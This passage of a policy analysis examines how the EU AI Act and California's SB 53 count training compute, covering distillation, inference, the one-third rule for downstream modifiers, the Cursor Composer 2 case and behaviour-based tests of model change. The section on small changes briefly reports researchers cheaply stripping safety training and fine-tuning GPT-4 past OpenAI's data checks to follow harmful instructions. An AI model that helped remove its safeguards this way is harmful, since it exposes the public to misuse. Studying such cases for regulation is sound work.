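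Many developers could train on their models' past conversations with customers, and it is unclear whether the computation used to generate the models' answers would then count. The annex requires providers to count the computation behind private synthetic data. A 70-billion-parameter model that generates a trillion tokens a day for customers uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, and would pass 10^25 in ten or eleven weeks if all of this counted. It probably shouldn't count, because recital 111 covers activities intended to enhance the model and these answers were intended for customers. But the annex does not say so, and a developer might generate answers both to serve customers and to improve the model.

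### Distillation and the reuse of models

Even a perfect count would measure only computation, and developers can gain capabilities in ways that add little to the total. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that could let a developer avoid a threshold, and suggest a legal amendment for each: fine-tuning, reusing a model to train another, expanding a model, and using more computation to run it. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines and SB 53, when the main US rule was the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked.

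They worried that the order did not clearly count fine-tuning. But they did not want to count every small change, since the Hugging Face website alone offered more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it used more than 15 per cent of the original training compute, either in one round or over several rounds combined.

The figure comes from a scaling law, which implies that reducing a model's average error by 2 per cent takes roughly 14.4 per cent more computation. A 2 per cent reduction is about the smallest that researchers could reliably detect. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that some methods achieve large gains with 1 per cent more computation or less. The EU and California set no minimum for added computation, except perhaps through the word "material" in SB 53. Having no minimum closes the gap left by methods that need little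 computation, but the problem of small updates that add up remains.

Distillation is the most important of the remaining gaps. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less computation. Related techniques for training AI agents sometimes achieved larger reductions. In one study of "kickstarting", in which an existing agent guides a new one, the new agent needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch.

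A company could also train a large teacher model, never release it, and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. In the EU, the duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, so they might not cover an unreleased teacher. Under SB 53, a company that has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. But the smaller model would be a frontier model only if its own total training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

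Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two possible amendments:

1. A distilled model is subject to the rules whenever its teacher is above the threshold.
2. The threshold is ten times lower for models made by reusing others, which means 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

The first option is simple, but it would cover very weak models. The developer of a student model with 100 million parameters would have the same duties as the developer of its teacher. Companies also can't always tell whether their training data contains another model's output, because so much of it is now on the web. A legislator would at least have to specify how much of the teacher's output the new model must have been trained on, or how much of the teacher's ability it must have acquired.

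The tenfold saving behind the second amendment is doubtful. Pistillo and Villalobos infer it partly from the fact that distilled models can be ten times smaller than their teachers, but a smaller model is not necessarily as capable. The experiments with a 60 per cent saving would justify lowering the threshold only to 4 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos also recognise that cheap techniques could bring many more developers under the rules. For example, a team of six made Orca, which learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

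The Commission has since made this gap explicit by excluding the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues argue against such exclusions, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but this left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had partly learned. However, counting the teacher's training is hard for a company that buys access to a competitor's model, because it usually doesn't know how much computation went into that model. And if a single teacher of 2 × 10^25 FLOP helped train 50 small models, counting its training would put all 50 above the EU threshold.

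In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models, that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This limit excluded very small distilled models. The state later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and it is uncertain whether the distillation clause survived. If New York now uses California's definition, a distilled model counts as a frontier model there only if its own total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

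Distillation also complicates enforcement. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their declared training compute, since their developers may have under-reported it. Well-distilled models would also look suspicious, even if their developers had followed the rules.

Model expansion is easier to deal with. A developer adds new, untrained parameters to an existing model and continues training, which can save between 20 and 76 per cent of the computation needed to train a model of the new size from scratch. The EU already counts the training behind the original weights, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the training in two. To offset the saving, Pistillo and Villalobos would also lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or even 2 × 10^24. But expansion is only one of many ways to train more efficiently,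 and a law that adjusted its threshold for each would need a long list of techniques and constant amendment.

### Computation at the time of use

Running a trained model is called inference. A developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and picking the best. Neither method adds to the model's total training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice all fail to address inference. SB 53's definition does not mention it either.

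The EU counts inference compute toward a model's training compute when the results become private training data. If a model generates a thousand solutions to a problem and the developer trains on the best one, the compute used to generate all thousand counts. None of it counts if the developer gives the best solution to a customer instead of training on it.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose to convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training, starting from a normal level of inference. A training run that makes the best use of its computation has about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 6PD formula gives C ≈ 120 × P², where C is training compute and P is the number of parameters. A model trained this way with 10^24 FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters and use about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token, which they round to 10^11.

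By their estimate, raising inference to between 100 and 1,000 times the normal level improves a model about as much as 100 times more training. In mathematics and programming the gains continue further, and 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. If a developer used 10^14 FLOP instead of 10^11, the law would treat its 10^24 model as if it had been trained with 10^26. (Their own example uses 10^15, which is four orders of magnitude above the normal level and not three, as they state.)

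*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a similar rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Many techniques stop helping well before that point, but developers have been raising the limit quickly. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

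Ord nevertheless objects to adding inference to the total. Current thresholds identify models that could be dangerous, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody used a model. The same model could be above the threshold when a research laboratory ran it on a problem for a week and below it when a company used it to sort emails. The provider might not know about either use when it released the model. Pistillo and Villalobos also have doubts, because heavy inference makes every answer more expensive and so may be an unattractive way to avoid the rules. It would also be hard to monitor, because hundreds of models are large enough to benefit from it.

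Ord suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained specifically to benefit from heavy inference. This would again test the model itself, so a provider could apply it before release. But developers now routinely train their leading models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would cover most important models and would be nearly the same as lowering the threshold for all models.

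Amendments that count computation that was actually performed, such as later fine-tuning, have worked better than those that convert something else into a notional amount of computation. The conversion rate differs between techniques and tasks and changes as methods improve. For distillation and inference, the Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities is probably a better tool than a more complicated formula for adding up compute.

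### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, the Department of Technology's annual review can only produce recommendations. The 10^26 figure is in the statute, so the Legislature would have to pass another law to change it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that an agency can update a definition faster, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court.

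A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models above a fixed compute threshold and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, the second test would have covered models trained with less and less computation. Legislators later replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded more models as computation became cheaper.

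The thresholds in the two versions of SB 1047 would have moved in opposite directions because they served different purposes. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to show regulators what the newest models can do should rise with the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues say those runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace the threshold would need to increase tenfold about every year and a half. The AI Act's text supports both purposes. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it regulates those models because of the harm they could do.

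Erben and colleagues favour the second purpose. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also consider setting it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then keep pace with the industry, but companies couldn't plan reliably and leading developers might time their disclosures to influence the figure.

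The number of models above 10^25 is uncertain, partly because many developers don't publish their training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 at the end of 2024. Erben and colleagues forecast the total for three dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. Bertuzzi expected tens of models in April 2026, which would be near the low end of that range.

The political argument had begun by July 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned of the technology's dangers, supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September, but by April 2026 it had not committed to a change.

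The question became more urgent on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even 50 models would leave fewer than one person for each, which is a strong practical argument for a higher threshold. The argument against raising it is that the existence of larger models does not make those between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP any safer, and better training methods keep making models of that size more capable.

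A higher threshold would also largely solve the problem of slow accumulation. At 5 × 10^22 FLOP a month, the provider with the 8 × 10^24 model would need about 150 years to reach 10^26. But the higher threshold would exempt many powerful distilled models. To cover those, the Commission would have to designate them one by one, which would take up some of the staff time the change was supposed to save.

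## When modifying another developer's model makes the modifier responsible

A provider that takes its own model from 8 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP with further training has to notify the Commission. If another company downloads the published weights and does the same training, perhaps nobody has to. The Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as one model only when the original provider makes or commissions the changes. For downstream modifiers, it instead compares the computation used for the modification with that used for the original model.

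### The legal test and the one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification must cause a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Similarly, under EU product law, a product may count as new after an overhaul intended to change its original performance, purpose or type.

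Few modifiers could tell with confidence whether their change was significant in this sense, so the Commission added an indicative criterion, the one-third rule. Under this rule, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

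Modifiers often don't know how much computation went into the original model. If the original provider hasn't told them and they can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the relative threshold with one of two fixed figures:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original model has systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) if it does not.

About 17,500 A100 chips running for a week at full rated speed would reach the higher figure, and about 175 would reach the lower one. The lower figure depends on the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed as current in July 2026.

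These fixed figures are nearly always stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model published its weights but nothing about its training, and a modifier used 10^23 FLOP. That is only 1.6 per cent of the original compute but three times the fixed figure. The modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute. It can read the number of parameters from the weights, so it usually lacks only the number of training tokens.

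It can also be unclear who modified a model, because many companies let customers fine-tune one through an online interface without handing over the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it says that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the one-third rule doesn't apply and the result is another version of the provider's model. According to CADE's summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later AI Office document also links responsibility to operational control over the resulting system.

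When a modifier becomes a provider, its duties are mostly limited to its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

### Why the threshold is relative

For ordinary further training, the one-third rule is really a rule about data. Further training leaves the number of parameters, P, unchanged, so P cancels out of the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D:

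(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

The modifier passes the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given dataset takes more computation on a larger model, so the same modification could exceed a fixed threshold on a large model but not on a small one. If the limit were 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for every model, someone modifying a 70-billion-parameter model would reach it after training on 5 trillion tokens, while someone modifying an 8-billion-parameter model would reach it only after about 44 trillion.

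Under the rule, the amount of new data that makes a modifier the provider depends on how much data the original developer used. Training on 5 trillion new tokens makes a company the provider if the original developer used 10 trillion tokens, but not if the developer used 30 trillion. This is somewhat reasonable because the same new data probably changes a heavily trained model less. But developers have been training models on more and more data, so modifiers have been able to use more new data without becoming providers.

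In reinforcement learning, too, computation can't be estimated from the amount of training data alone, because the model also has to generate attempts. For example, a modifier might generate ten attempts for each one it trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so each token used in training requires 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter. If all of this counts, the modifier reaches the threshold after training on about a thirteenth of the original number of tokens. All of it counts when the original model has systemic risk, but for other models the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the weights.

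The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a third more computation would lower a model's average error by about 4 per cent, a gain that researchers could detect but that is modest. The Commission's better argument is that this much training normally involves a lot of new data, which regulators, copyright holders and firms using the model may want to know about.

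### A model above 10^25 FLOP with no responsible provider

Suppose company A publishes the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Company B trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the result in the EU under its own name. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But B used only 31 per cent as much compute as A, so it isn't a provider under the one-third rule. A is the provider only of the model it released, which is still below the threshold at 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

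If B had used just 8 per cent more compute, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have been the provider. The cumulative total includes the compute used to train the existing weights, so B's model would have been above 10^25 FLOP. B would then have owed the full systemic-risk duties, which are the heaviest in this part of the Act, instead of having no duties.

B may not be able to tell whether it is above or below the threshold. A's reported figure is allowed to be off by 30 per cent, so if A reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and a third of it from 1.9 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24.

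A single round of further training can produce this gap only when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, since adding a third to any smaller amount leaves the total below 10^25. The range is narrow, but a developer that wants to avoid the systemic-risk duties has a reason to stop training just below 10^25.

The gap is wider for merged models. Someone could make the merged model from the earlier example, with its total of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, by averaging the published weights of two companies' models. That person would use far less than a third of the compute used to train either original.

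Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification that stays below the threshold. The law firm thinks they imply that the original provider is responsible. This would be hard on company A, which may never learn that B's version exists.

Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could instead argue that B significantly changed the model's systemic risk by taking it past 10^25 FLOP. However, this argument would rest more on the model's legal class than on its behaviour, since a model at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is probably not much more dangerous than one at 8 × 10^24. Designating the model as having systemic risk would not settle who is responsible either, because the duties would fall on the model's provider and the Commission would still have to decide who that is.

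### Several modifiers in a row

The gap grows when one company builds on another's modification. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and three companies modify it in turn, each adding 30 per cent to the total compute already used.

| Modifier | Computation added | Share of the model it received | Share of the first model | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% | 6.5 × 10^24 |
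| Second | 1.95 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Third | 2.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 51% | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The final model has used 1.3^3, or about 2.2, times the training compute of the original model. The modifiers contributed more than half of that compute, and the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If each company compares the compute it added with the compute used to train the model it downloaded, none of them is a provider.

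The guidelines tell modifiers to compare their training with that of "the original model", but don't define that term for a chain of modifications. For the third company, it could mean the model it downloaded or the one that started the chain. The starting model fits the Commission's logic better, because the first modifier never became a provider and so, in law, arguably never made a new model. On this reading, the second and third companies both exceed the threshold.

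Companies could stay below the threshold by making smaller additions. If every modifier added 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, each addition would be at most 30 per cent of the first model's compute, and the fourth would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To prevent this, the Commission would have to add up all the modifications since the last version that had a provider, much as Pistillo and Villalobos proposed adding up several rounds of fine-tuning. But then a company that added 4 per cent to a model could become responsible because of earlier modifications by companies it had no connection with, and it would need records from all of them.

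The guidelines also don't address a company that modifies the same model several times. If it adds 20 per cent in spring and 20 per cent in autumn, it seems reasonable to count 40 per cent. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by dividing its work into stages.

### A real case: Cursor's Composer 2

When the European Commission published the rule, it expected few modifiers to meet its threshold and described the rule as "primarily forward-looking". By March 2026, at least one company had probably exceeded the threshold several times over.

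Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another developer's model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the base was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, after users spotted references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that one of Cursor's founders conceded "it was a miss" to leave this out.

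Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitated real sessions with its product, updating all of the model's weights.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor would then have used three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. A modifier becomes a provider once its own training exceeds a quarter of the combined total. The newsletter *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85 per cent for Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026 and says it built from the same Kimi weights. Cursor's compute would then be 17 times the threshold.

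These shares come from brief public statements, and the reports differ slightly. The Decoder describes the quarter as a share of pre-training only. If that is right, Cursor's total share is larger, because the pre-training figure leaves out its reinforcement learning.

The rules on which computation counts create more doubt. If Kimi K2.5 does not have systemic risk, the computation Cursor used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning doesn't count towards the one-third test. Cursor would still exceed the threshold unless almost 90 per cent of its computation went to generating attempts. This is conceivable, since generating attempts can take far more computation than learning from them, but all of the computation used for continued pre-training counts.

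The modification also seems significant under the legal test itself. During reinforcement learning, the model's average success rate rose, and so did its chance of solving a task at least once in several tries. Cursor takes this as evidence that the model learned to solve new problems rather than just becoming more reliable on ones it could already solve.

Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. Narrowing a model changes its generality, which can make the modifier a provider, but a model that is narrow enough falls outside the rules. The argument is probably weak here because Composer 2 can search the web, write plans and answer questions, and the Commission treats code as a form of text.

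If Cursor is the provider of a general-purpose model, that model may well have systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion for each token, and the 6PD formula uses the smaller number for such models. If Cursor quadrupled the original compute, Composer 2 is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold as long as training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to 13 trillion tokens. The Commission's examples include far smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens.

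In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, a third company that hosted the training platform under a commercial agreement. Because control over the weights matters to the Commission, hosting arrangements like this could make it unclear who the modifier is. In this case it is most likely Cursor, which chose the data and designed the training.

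The case supports the Commission's decision to write a rule before many companies needed it. It also shows a limit of relying on companies to apply the rule themselves. Outsiders would not have known that Composer 2 was a modified model if users had not investigated.

### How California treats modifiers

SB 53 has no separate test for modifiers. In the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. Only the person's own computation counts, so a company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to another developer's model of 2 × 10^26 is not a frontier developer, although this 45 per cent increase would be well above the EU's threshold for modifiers.

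The gap from the first test case is therefore wider in California. If company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 2.5 × 10^25, the result seems to be a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. Two companies could bring a model to almost 2 × 10^26 operations this way. In the EU, a model can reach only about 1.3 times the threshold before a single modifier becomes responsible.

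Cursor is based in California, but Composer 2 probably does not make it a frontier developer. Cursor's three-quarters share of the compute would reach 10^26 operations only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 170 trillion tokens, nearly five times the largest amount in the Commission's examples. Cursor has since said it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Cursor's status as a modifier would not matter for that model under either law.

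SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53, dealt with modifiers explicitly. It used the term "covered model" for a model above its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The National Law Review reports that a later version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million.

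Below that limit, the result was a "covered model derivative". The term also covered unmodified copies, and copies that somebody had connected to new tools or stripped of safeguards without fine-tuning. The original developer had to take reasonable precautions against its model's derivatives causing mass casualties or comparable harm. A modified version of a covered model therefore always had a responsible developer. SB 53 and the EU guidelines don't guarantee this.

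SB 1047 had its own weaknesses. Its fine-tuning limit applied only to models that were already covered, so it would not have applied to B's addition to a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. The limit was also fixed, so it would have become stricter as models grew. It equalled 30 per cent of the compute of a model at the threshold, but would have been only 3 per cent for a model ten times larger. The bill partly addressed this by letting a state agency change the compute figures from 2027.

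Critics of SB 1047 objected that it held developers responsible for what others did with their models. SB 53 avoids this objection, but in doing so leaves most modifiers outside the law.

### Other ways to decide which modifiers to cover

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare 15 criteria that lawmakers could use to decide which modifiers to regulate. They think a good criterion tracks risk closely, is easy to measure and hard to game, and doesn't cover too many people. None of the 15 meets all of these conditions. The table groups some closely related criteria.

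| Criterion | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure; selects firms that can afford compliance | Poor guide to risk |
| Modifier's control over the weights | Selects those best able to reduce risk | May seem to penalise open models |
| Cost of the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; modifiers can stop just below the limit |
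| Type of modification | Some types, such as altering safeguards, indicate risk fairly well | Ignores the size of the change; new techniques escape |
| Computation used | Easy to measure | Same as for cost |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | More precise than the type of change | Misses small but dangerous datasets and changes other than fine-tuning |
| Kind of fine-tuning data | Selects dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
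| Gain in performance | Likely to track some risks well | Requires tests after the modification |
| Rise in the cost of running the model | Likely to track some risks well | Applies only to some techniques |
| How the modifier releases the model | May predict misuse | Misses risks from other kinds of release |
| Size or training compute of the original | Larger models are generally more capable | Ignores the modification itself |
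| What the original developer allows or monitors | Can encourage modifiers to choose models with good controls | May make developers too restrictive or penalise open models |

A cost limit would be convenient because companies know what they spend. But the price of computation falls over time, so a fixed sum would pay for larger and larger modifications. A limit relative to the original developer's costs would avoid this, but the modifier is even less likely to know those costs than the original model's training compute.

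A threshold based on the amount of data is a more serious alternative. Williams and colleagues suggest it because modifiers may not be able to calculate their compute. The formula in this section shows that, for ordinary further training, a third of the data is equivalent to a third of the compute, and tokens are easier to count. But in reinforcement learning, a modifier may use a small set of tasks and an enormous amount of compute, so a data threshold could have missed much of Cursor's work.

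Rules based on the type of modification tend to cover too many people. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a classification by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg in which fine-tuning and distillation count as substantial modifications, while adding instructions or a searchable database usually does not. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face reportedly hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them modified from others. If all fine-tuning counted, a large share of the people who uploaded them could become providers.

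Williams and colleagues therefore propose combining criteria. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and one of two further conditions applied:

1. The modifier had intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
2. The modifier had other reasons to believe that the change might create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of computation.

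For modifications that use a lot of computation, they suggest starting with a threshold of perhaps a tenth of the one that brings original models into the regime. A tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold would be 10^24 FLOP.

This proposal would cover someone who used very little compute to remove a powerful model's safeguards, whom the one-third rule misses. But if the regulated models were those with systemic risk, it would miss company B, because A's model was below 10^25 FLOP, and it might miss Cursor for the same reason. A regulator could use both tests, since the one-third rule is better at finding companies that have become major developers by building on someone else's model, and the combined test is better at finding dangerous changes to models that are already powerful.

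### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third rule is that a modifier can make a model much more dangerous with very little computation. Williams and colleagues review experiments in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of open models while leaving most of their abilities intact. Another team used OpenAI's own fine-tuning interface to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and evaded the company's checks on training data. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning on harmless datasets can weaken safeguards by accident. A test based on whether the modifier knowingly altered the safeguards would miss those accidental cases too.

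The European Commission has a reasonable answer for models with systemic risk. It justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of many smaller ones. Removing safeguards from published weights is among the most predictable modifications, so the original provider should consider it before publishing the weights.

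Practical considerations also favour a high threshold. Modifiers are numerous, and many are small. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. The European Commission says that businesses that modify models should become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". Williams and colleagues find that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, although this may be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

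The one-third rule is less simple than the Commission suggests, because a modifier must know how much computation another company used as well as its own. A developer needs only its own figure for the 10^23 test for general-purpose models, which a Commission spokesperson called fairly straightforward, The Stack reported. Endal and colleagues, who advise or work for businesses that use AI, doubt that many modifiers can reliably estimate the other company's computation.

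Endal and colleagues also find it unclear whether a modifier can become a provider without passing the compute threshold. Under the guidelines, a change that uses little computation could still be significant enough to make the modifier a provider. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, which sounds more like a definition. Endal and colleagues describe two ways businesses can respond. A cautious company documents every modification as if it were a provider, while a more pragmatic one does so only if the modification passes the threshold or clearly changes the model's behaviour or risks. The second approach is cheaper but harder to defend if the Commission disagrees.

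The Commission's answer about foreseeable changes does not help with models below the systemic-risk threshold, because their original providers have no duty to assess such risks. If someone removes the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter model with a few hours of fine-tuning, the one-third rule does not make them a provider, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require anyone to assess the result.

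## Measuring change by behaviour instead of compute

The one-third rule does not catch the removal of a model's safeguards when it takes only a few hours, but testing the model before and after would reveal the difference. Compute is only a proxy for the significant change that the Commission's legal test requires, so an obvious alternative is to measure the change directly.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, worked out how a regulator could measure change by behaviour. The Joint Research Centre published the paper in October 2025 as one of six expert studies, three months after the Commission settled on its compute rule. They argue only that a change in behaviour is relevant to deciding whether a modified model counts as new, perhaps as one criterion among several. They don't believe there is an objectively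 correct point at which it becomes a different model.

On this approach, storing the weights in another file format or running them on other chips can never produce a new model, as long as the outputs are identical. Fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning (removing some of the weights) and unlearning (making a model forget something) can all change a model's behaviour.

### Capability profiles

The method that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer starts with a capability profile, a short list of scores for broad abilities. They take the abilities from a companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, which selects four from a longer list of 14:

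- attention and search, such as finding the relevant facts in a long document;
- comprehension and compositional expression, meaning understanding and producing language or other meaningful content;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from a few examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The scores come from a test battery called ADeLe, which contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model used written rubrics to rate how much of each ability every question demands. For example, a question may demand little searching but a lot of reasoning.

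To score a model on reasoning, an evaluator groups the questions by how much reasoning they demand and drops any that demand more of another ability than of reasoning. The model's score is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This score should stay about the same if the evaluator switches to other questions, whereas an ordinary benchmark percentage depends on how hard the questions are.

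Burden and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.30 over the four domains, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33. Meta's Llama models with 90 billion and 405 billion parameters averaged 3.63 and 3.73. These models are all old now, but their scores give a sense of the scale.

### Total change or largest change

The next step is to turn two profiles into one number. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the differences in all four domains, whether gains or losses. The main alternative they consider is the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest single difference.

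The two can rank the same modifications in opposite orders. The profiles in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Attention and search | Comprehension and expression | Conceptualisation and learning | Quantitative and logical reasoning | L1 distance | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 | | |
| After broad further training | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
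| After training on mathematics | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The broad training changed the model more as measured by L1 distance, but the mathematics training changed it three times as much as measured by largest difference. A regulator that set the threshold at an L1 distance of 1.0 would count only the broadly trained model as new, while one that set it at a largest difference of 0.5 would count only the mathematics model as new. For comparison, the averages above imply an L1 distance of at least 5.7 between GPT-4o and o1, and at least 0.4 between the two Llama models.

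Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it includes every domain and because successive changes add up. If a second company takes the mathematics model and raises its comprehension by 0.9, the L1 distance from the original doubles to 1.8, while the largest difference stays at 0.9. This would help with the chains of modifiers that cause trouble for the one-third rule, since a regulator could add the distances each company reported. The sum is exact only if no company reverses another's change. Otherwise it overstates the total, and somebody has to compare the last model with the first.

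The preference for L1 also reflects a view about which changes matter. L1 suits a regulator that cares about broad improvement, but it can miss a large jump in one ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the largest difference is better for checking that no single capability has changed too much. A regulator could also set a limit on each measure.

### Comparing answers one by one

A model's profile can stay the same while its answers change. For example, a model might score 70 per cent at some level of difficulty both before and after fine-tuning, but get different questions right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), which covers 119 changes to models, found that results on individual questions can change much more than overall accuracy, even when overall accuracy changes only slightly.

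To detect such changes, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised it to study what happens when AI models grade or train one another. It compares the probabilities that two models give to each option in a multiple-choice test:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

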